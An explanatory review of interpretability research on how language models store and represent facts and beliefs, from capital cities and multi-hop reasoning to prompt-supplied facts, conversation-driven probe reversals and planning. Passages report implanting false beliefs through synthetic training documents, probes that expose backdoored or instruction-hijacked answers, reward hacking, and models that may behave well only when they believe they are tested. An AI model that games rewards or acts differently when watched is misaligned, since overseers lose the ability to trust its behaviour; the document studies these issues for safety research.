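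A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained probes on these and 20 untouched facts, leaving out one subject at a time, to search for any direction that separates true from false. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the invented news from after the model's training data ended and three of the five invented news items from before then. Even where the probes identified a fact as false, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and one of the probes seemed partly to measure how normal a statement was.

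#### What makes the difference

Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Compared with paraphrases of one text, varied documents greatly improved answers to indirect questions but hardly improved answers to direct ones. Even rank-one weight changes, the kind that ROME makes to a single matrix, could implant strong beliefs after ten passes through the documents. Editing may therefore fail more because it teaches a model one sentence about a fact, without its connections to other facts, than because its changes are small.

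Training on documents also has drawbacks. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists easily detected internal traces and damage to capabilities. An implanted belief also doesn't always have the wider effects expected of it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents describing a world in which AI systems that game their training rewards are helping safety research. The documents were meant to stop such gaming from making a model misbehave more broadly, but they didn't.

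Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same depth of belief without new training for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put new facts in the tag, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked how high Canada's capital is. An answer counted only if it followed the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When repeatedly challenged, the model abandoned a belief set this way more easily than one implanted by training on that fact alone.

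To check whether the model was only acting as if it believed the facts in the tag, Sutradhar and Roger translated its middle-layer activations into words and counted terms like "false" and "mistaken". The count was high when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but in the trained model it was about as low as for true facts. They also tried rewarding the model for never mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning, which raised its scores on several tests. They warn that such a reward could teach a model not to mention the source of a fact without strengthening its belief in the fact.

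## How far findings about static world facts extend

Researchers have mostly studied facts like the capital of France, whether they looked for them in the weights, edited them or implanted false versions. Someone auditing a model will often care more about other beliefs, for instance whether it thinks that the user is a child or that nobody is checking its work. The case for extending the findings to such beliefs is a short argument:

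1. Researchers can find representations of static world facts, such as capitals, inside language models.
2. A model's other beliefs are the same kind of thing.
3. Researchers can therefore find representations of those beliefs too.

The earlier experiments only partly support the first premise. Researchers can often read a country's capital from a model's activations, but they haven't found a single part of the weights that stores it. The second premise is an assumption that needs its own evidence.

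Evan Hubinger's hopes for the BERT experiments in 2021 depended on a similar step. He thought erasing whole relations had the most concrete safety uses, if someone could scale it up to remove everything a model knows about a subject. Developers might then ensure that a "microscope AI", a system that people study for its knowledge instead of letting it act, contains no model of humans. They might also keep an agent myopic, or concerned only with the near term, by preventing it from modeling the future.

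A commenter replied that this would require a complete list of what the model must not know, and a way to delete it all without breaking the network. The commenter thought the first requirement probably ruled the proposal out, and doubted that the experiments showed anything about more advanced knowledge. The experimenters could erase birthplaces because they had a list of people, a list of places and a few sentences that connect them. Nobody has a similar list for knowledge of humans. It would have to include the many things a model picks up from dialogue without reading them stated, such as that people resent being interrupted. A model might also infer a deleted fact from the facts that remain.

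### What makes capitals special

The Paris fact has at least five properties that many beliefs lack.

| Property of the Paris fact | What depends on it | A belief without it |
|---|---|---|
| Its subject is short | Tracing and editing at the subject's last token | The user is losing patience |
| Its answer is one word | Comparing the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" | Why the French monarchy fell |
| Training text repeats it often | A lasting link in the weights | The user's sister lives in Peru |
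| It stays true | Fixed labels for training and testing probes | Who is president of South Korea |
| People agree how to check it | Deciding whether a reading is correct | Whether the model is conscious |

The first two properties mainly make experiments easier. A model might represent the causes of a revolution much as it represents a country's capital, and its representation of the causes would just be harder to measure. Without the third property, researchers have to look for something other than a fact stored in the weights, because the weights can't contain where a user's sister lives if the user has only just mentioned her. Without the last two, researchers may be unable to say what a correct reading would be.

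### Facts the model has to infer

A model can infer that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas without having read it, if it knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers, with 30 million features that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For this prompt, they traced which features influenced one another and the answer.

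In the substitute model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To check whether the original model worked the same way, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in it. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. In the most direct test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

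This is good evidence that the model computed a middle step and used it. However, the model also had a shortcut to "Austin" that operated alongside the two-step route. If an engineer edited the capital of Texas to "Houston", the answer about Dallas should change too, but the shortcut would still push the model towards "Austin". Such shortcuts may be one reason why editing a fact often fails to change answers that depend on it.

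The Dallas prompt is also an example that Lindsey and colleagues chose from their successes. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even in those cases it captures only a small part of what the model does.

#### How often models use the middle step

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, measured this on 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the middle step is Stevie Wonder. They tested each step separately:

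1. They replaced another song, such as "Thriller", with "Superstition" and checked whether the vector at the end of the song's title now gave a higher probability to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". It did in about 70% of cases.
2. They changed the activations to strengthen this recall of Stevie Wonder, and checked whether the model's answer became more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases.

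A model that ignored the middle step would pass each test half the time by chance, and both tests 25% of the time. The models passed both in about 40% of cases. That is close to the product of the separate pass rates, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is the rate expected if the two results were independent, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. Results varied widely by prompt type, and in up to 23% of the types the models passed both tests more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first test but not on the second.

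A rise in probability is a lenient standard, since going from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as a success. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-7B on 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, using a stricter standard: the author's name must be among the ten highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a prompt that asks directly for the author, 78% of the facts met this standard in layer 26. In the prompt "The person who wrote [the work] died in", the vector at the middle step met it for at most 0.1% of the facts in every layer from 8 to 26.

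The author could still have been present there in a form that the output table doesn't reveal. To test whether this form was the problem, the experimenters replaced the vector at the middle step with one the model produces when it reads the author's name. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose from 27% to 39%. They also fitted a linear rule on half of the authors to convert the original vectors into these replacements, but it didn't help with the other half. An auditor would therefore need more than one simple rule to read the same fact in both kinds of prompt.

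#### Why single facts don't always combine

Language models often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion weights on 20 two-step chains. The models correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions about each step, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in the first of several wordings. They often gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

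Much larger models also have this difficulty with facts from memory. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models had to answer questions without writing out their reasoning. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and among 16 misleading chains, all three models combined up to three facts with at least 94% accuracy. When they had to recall the facts from their weights, accuracy was between 37% and 64% for two steps and at most 12% for four or more, although the weights stored every fact involved. So the models can combine facts, but they can't reliably retrieve a stored fact in a form the next step can use.

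How far the findings extend also depends on how the model learned the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after further training on invented facts, failed to combine two of them but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This complicates the argument from static facts, because a model can answer a direct question about an invented fact as well as one about Paris and still fail to use that fact in an inference.

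#### The order of the steps

A model's answer to a multi-step question can become readable before a middle step does, which shouldn't happen if the model works through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested the order in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a different prompt and has the model write out what the vector contains. They found the expected order for two-step questions. But on four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, and the first middle step wasn't readable at the subject until layer 5.6.

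Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related items at once, including likely answers, and that later attention layers select among them. The early answer could also be a guess based on the question's wording that later steps confirm. Because readings from early layers are noisy, the researchers repeated the analysis with filters. The inversion remained for Llama 3 on four-step questions.

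Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying the middle step to the end of the prompt. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes a search for heads that matter only when the model has to infer the middle step, not when the prompt supplies it. In one case, a vector from a Korean question made the model write the correct middle step, "Australia", in English. A head that carries Australia in one question would carry Texas in another, so it doesn't hold either fact.

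An inferred fact meets fewer of the five demands than the Paris fact. The weights don't store the conclusion separately unless the model has also learned it as a shortcut, in which case the model can reach it through either the shortcut or the inference. The results from Qwen2.5-7B are evidence against two of the demands, stability and simple reading. An engineer can change the conclusion by swapping the middle step in the activations, as in the California example, but nobody tested whether other conclusions about Texas stay the same in that run.

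### Facts that change with time

The correct object of a triple such as (South Korea, president, X) depends on the year, so the fact needs the year as a fourth item and the model has to distinguish several presidents. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) investigated how three models do this, using prompts like "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". Their facts covered presidents, chief executives, defence and athletes' teams in 1999, 2004 and 2009.

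For each fact that depends on the year, Park and colleagues looked for the connections whose removal most reduced the probability of the right answer. They did the same for facts that don't depend on the year, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit or the value of a Roman numeral. Most of the MLP layers they found were used for both kinds of fact. In Llama-2-7B, however, two attention heads, which they call "temporal heads", appeared in almost every set of connections for year-dependent facts and in none for the others. The table shows the effect of setting these heads' outputs to zero. The first two columns give the average probability of the right answer, and the third gives a score for general knowledge questions.

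| Model | Dated facts | Undated facts | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage from ablating the heads is small and fairly specific to dated facts. The models lost between 12% and 27% of the probability they had given to the right answer, so they kept most of their ability to use the year. After the ablation, Llama-2 often named someone who held the office in a different year, which suggests that the heads help to select a president but don't store the presidents. The same two heads also contribute to answers about football teams and chief executives.

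An intervention supports this reading. Llama-2 wrongly answered "Vladimir Putin" to a question about a year in which Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia. Park and colleagues averaged the output of one temporal head over prompts that the model handled well, and added the average to the run at the position of the date. The model then answered "Dmitry Medvedev". Their example source prompt concerns South Korea, so the added value probably conveyed the year and not Medvedev's name.

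The heads also responded, though less strongly, when the prompt replaced "2004" with "the year of the Summer Olympics in Athens", so they don't respond only to digits. They weren't involved at all in the Roman numerals or other number facts. With a looser threshold for inclusion, the search found backup heads that were involved only in dated facts.

A temporal head is an access point, like an entity cell. It is partly specific and partly stable across ways of giving the date, but it isn't sufficient for any fact, and the backup heads suggest that the year can also reach the answer by other routes. The intervention changed activations for only one run, so it doesn't show whether an engineer could edit the weights to change the model's answer for who was president in 2009 without affecting its answer for 2004. Park and colleagues also didn't try to read a dated fact from the model's internals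 with a probe.

To answer a question without a date, such as who is president now, a model must also assume a current date. A model whose training text ends in 2025 may store the right president for that year and give the same name in 2028. An auditor who reads the stored name correctly still can't tell whether the model believes this person holds office today or only held it when the text was written.

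### Facts supplied by the prompt

Users often tell models things that no training text contained. These facts exist only in the activations, but in some ways they are easier to study, because the experimenter decides what is true, can change it at will, and knows where it appears in the input.

#### Who lives where

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to read facts stated in a prompt from the activations of Tulu-2, a model with 13 billion weights. Suppose the prompt says that Greg lives in Peru and Laura lives in Italy. Ordinary probes can detect Greg, Peru, Laura and Italy at their tokens, but they would detect the same four items if the prompt put Greg in Italy and Laura in Peru. An auditor therefore also needs to know which country the model has connected with each name.

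Earlier research had suggested that each of these vectors is the sum of a content part, such as "Greg" or "Peru", and a binding part that is similar for items that belong together. Suppose the binding part is (1, 0) for Greg and Peru and (0, 1) for Laura and Italy. Multiplying two binding parts entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 for Greg and Peru but 0 for Greg and Italy, so an auditor can conclude that Greg lives in Peru.

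To find the directions that contain the binding part, Feng and colleagues first removed the difference between the two people's binding parts by moving both to their midpoint. The model could then only guess which country went with which name. Next they looked for pairs of small changes, x to a name's vector and y to a country's vector, that restore the connection when made together. If F(x, y) is the probability of the right country, they calculated the second derivative

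H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF.

If x and y each had one dimension, F might be 0.5 + 0.1xy. Starting from x = y = 0, changing only x leaves F at 0.5, but changing both to 1 raises it to 0.6. The mixed second derivative is 0.1. In the real model, this derivative is a matrix, H, and its strongest directions show where names and countries have to match. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough.

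The researchers tested these directions on prompts about three people. In all 40 layers, they swapped the part of two names' vectors that lies in the 50 directions and left the rest unchanged. The model then assigned each of the two people the other's country and still answered correctly about the third. Swapping along random directions never had this effect unless it also swapped the names' content. The directions came from prompts about two people, so the fact that they also work for three is evidence that the model has a general way of connecting items.

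The complete method first detects names and attributes, then pairs those whose binding parts are most similar, and writes each pair as a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru). Feng and colleagues built the probes with simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. The propositions matched the prompt better than the model's answers did in three situations where the model answered unfaithfully because of instructions hidden in the prompt, a backdoor from training, or gender bias.

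The experiment used a very small world, though. Each person had a home country, an occupation and a favourite food, so the type of attribute was enough for the probe to identify the relation. It could not have distinguished a person who was born in Peru from one who lives there. The similarity measure also had trouble separating the second person from the third, even though swapping countries worked for them.

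Within that world, facts from the prompt do well on readability and on stability across wordings and two languages. An experimenter can also change one connection without changing a third person's. Localisation is harder to judge. The 50 directions make up only about 1% of the stream, but they are shared by every pair of name and country, and the experimenters intervened on them in every layer. The experimenters also didn't test whether the model contains a second record of the same connection.

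#### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A prompt can also contradict something the model has stored. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give a case where the model should accept the correction. Argentina were the men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match needs to use the result given in a prompt. But the model should not accept every false statement that someone puts in a prompt.

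Researchers tested 31 models from four families with prompts that asserted a false capital, for example London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. They used 47,299 of these prompts, covering 218 countries, and smaller sets for five other relations. On average, the models gave the memorised answer for 30% of capitals, 58% of official languages and only 7% of companies' founders and headquarters. The low figures are partly because the smaller models couldn't recall many of the founders even without a false statement. Larger models generally relied more on memory.

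The outcome changed greatly when only the wording did, which it shouldn't if it depended on how firmly a model held the fact. In Qwen3-14B, asking for the capital in a question instead of a sentence that begins "Of course" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Placing a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question also changed the results, but the direction varied by model. With 128 tokens of the passage, Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital in 93% of cases, up from 29%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same passage made false answers less common, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively.

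Only a coherent passage elaborating on the false statement had the same effect on all 31 models, making them more likely to repeat it. Post-training made the Ministral Instruct models 41 points more likely to give the memorised capital, but made the Qwen3 models 10 points less likely to do so.

The stored link between Poland and Warsaw was the same in every case, and only its influence on the answer varied. When Fouilhé and colleagues applied each model's output table to the last token's vector at each layer, the two candidate answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. An auditor who read "Warsaw" from an earlier layer might correctly report what the model had memorised and still not know which city it would name.

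Capitals are easy to study because they are repeated often, and this repetition also affects whether a model keeps its memorised answer. Of the 31 models, 17 were more likely to keep the memorised capital of a country that people mention more often. The correlation disappeared in the largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they had learned even rare facts well from their much larger training sets. Results about famous countries may therefore exaggerate how firmly a small model holds obscure facts.

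#### Estimates instead of facts

Many useful beliefs are uncertain estimates, such as how long a repair will take. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a simple case by giving Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn at random from a distribution with, say, a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so it had in effect estimated both the mean and the spread.

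As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the model's vectors moved along a smooth curve. Varying the spread produced another curve. A set of linear probes, one for each of nine means, identified the right mean with 87% accuracy before the later layers and 99% in the last layer. But each probe worked only near the means it was trained on, so a probe that separated 300 from 350 was of little use for means much further along the curve.

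The curve also makes it harder to change the estimate's mean without changing its spread. Suppose the vectors for means of 300, 500 and 700 lie on a semicircle at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The point halfway between the vectors for 300 and 700 is (0, 0), which is not the vector for 500. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the model's activations along the straight line from 300 to 700, the model's estimate passed through 500, but its spread became much too large. Moving along the curve changed the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

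When the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's mean adjusted quickly. The model's spread widened, as it should when the evidence conflicts, and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

These results meet the requirement of simple reading only if the auditor may use a different linear rule for each part of the range, and the requirement of separate change only if the engineer knows the curve. Neither problem arises for the capital of France, because the possible answers, such as Paris and Lyon, are discrete and have no values between them. It is still uncertain whether beliefs about ordinary subjects form similar curves, since numbers have a natural order and this task had only two quantities to estimate. The experiments also didn't test which components compute the estimate or whether a second set could replace them.

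### Beliefs about the conversation and the model itself

A conversation changes what is true within it. It may also change what a model represents as true in general, which would undermine truth probes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. For each set of questions they calculated

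margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

where φ is the classifier's score for an answer to question q. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3, and the classifier now labels the wrong answer as the factual one.

Researchers first trained a classifier on questions without any earlier conversation. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the classifier's margin between true and false answers became negative. The classifier had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that this instruction couldn't reverse.

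Even the improved direction reversed in two longer conversations, one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end of each, the classifier labelled the wrong answers to questions about the conversation's topic as factual, while its readings for basic science stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

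| Questions about | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

This is the most direct evidence against the second premise of the argument from static facts. Within one conversation with one model, the same classifier's readings stayed the same for general facts but reversed for the facts under discussion. An auditor who had validated the classifier on basic science would have had no warning of the reversal.

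Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role when the readings reversed, and that its underlying knowledge had probably not changed. When they gave it a script in which two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The effect was about as strong when the model read a conversation produced by another model as when it took part in one itself, but much weaker after a clearly fictional story. If they are right, the direction tracks what is true for the current speaker, much as a pattern for "true in this story" would.

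The study covered only a few conversations and measured activations after the model had already received an answer, so those activations may not have influenced what the model would have said. In separate experiments that changed activations before the answer, the same change sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion one showed little change, so reversals could be stronger in larger models.

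Beliefs of this kind are not stable, and a simple method can read them from the model's internals only until the conversation moves the model into another role. Changing them is unreliable for the same reason. These experiments give little evidence about where the model stores such a belief or whether it keeps a single copy, because they measured directions in whole layers and did not search for the components that produce those directions.

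Questions about consciousness are also hard to score, because someone has to decide that the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is no, and there is no agreed way to check. The researchers included the chakra conversation partly because its right answers are less open to dispute.

#### Whether a model takes itself to be under test

Safety researchers particularly want to know whether a model believes it is being tested, since it could then behave well only for the test. This belief has almost none of the properties that make facts about capital cities easy to study. It is true in some conversations and false in others, so the weights can store at most what tests usually look like, not whether the current conversation is one. The prompt also may not mention the test, in which case there is no subject token to examine.

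Researchers have tried to steer models along directions associated with awareness of being tested. Such directions are easy to find but hard to interpret. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe to distinguish exercises in published tests from real users' messages. The exercises may be tidier, have clearer right answers and contain fewer spelling mistakes. The probe could separate the two sets by these features alone, even if the model did not represent that it was being tested. A similar problem arises when a probe learns to recognise France and supplies "Paris" itself.

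A fairer experiment would use pairs of prompts that differ in one piece of evidence, such as a remark that the company in the prompt doesn't exist. The experimenter could check whether the probe's reading changes, whether a different kind of evidence changes it in the same way, and whether moving the activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour on a task where being watched matters. The experimenter could also repeat the reading late in a long conversation, because the reversals in Gemma suggest that a direction that means "this is a test" in the first message may mean something else by the fiftieth.

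### Goals and plans

When researchers train probes and score edits, they rely on the fact that a factual belief can be right or wrong. A model's goal, such as winning a chess game, is neither right nor wrong, and it has no equivalent of the object "Paris" that completes "The capital of France is".

A model can store a fact about a goal without having the goal. Training text describes chess players as wanting to win and AI assistants as meant to be helpful, so researchers might find a link in the model from "AI assistant" through "goal" to "helpfulness". They might even change "helpfulness" to "profit", and the model might then output that AI assistants aim at profit. Neither result would show what the model pursues when it carries out a task. To learn that, researchers would have to find something that guides the model's choices in many situations and show that changing it changes those choices.

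Deleting facts about the future would at best make an agent worse at long-term planning, which falls short of the myopia Hubinger hopes for. The agent could still have preferences about the distant future, and it could recover many of the deleted facts from its prompt.

Plans are temporary, and researchers have found at least one kind by looking for it directly. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing those features at the line break and activating one for "green" changed the likely last word, but the same intervention at any other token had no effect.

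The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The planned words they did find were easier to locate than most facts, since each occupied a single position and clearly affected what followed. But the weights don't store the fact that this line will end in "rabbit", and searching for stored facts about rabbits would not have led anyone to the line break.
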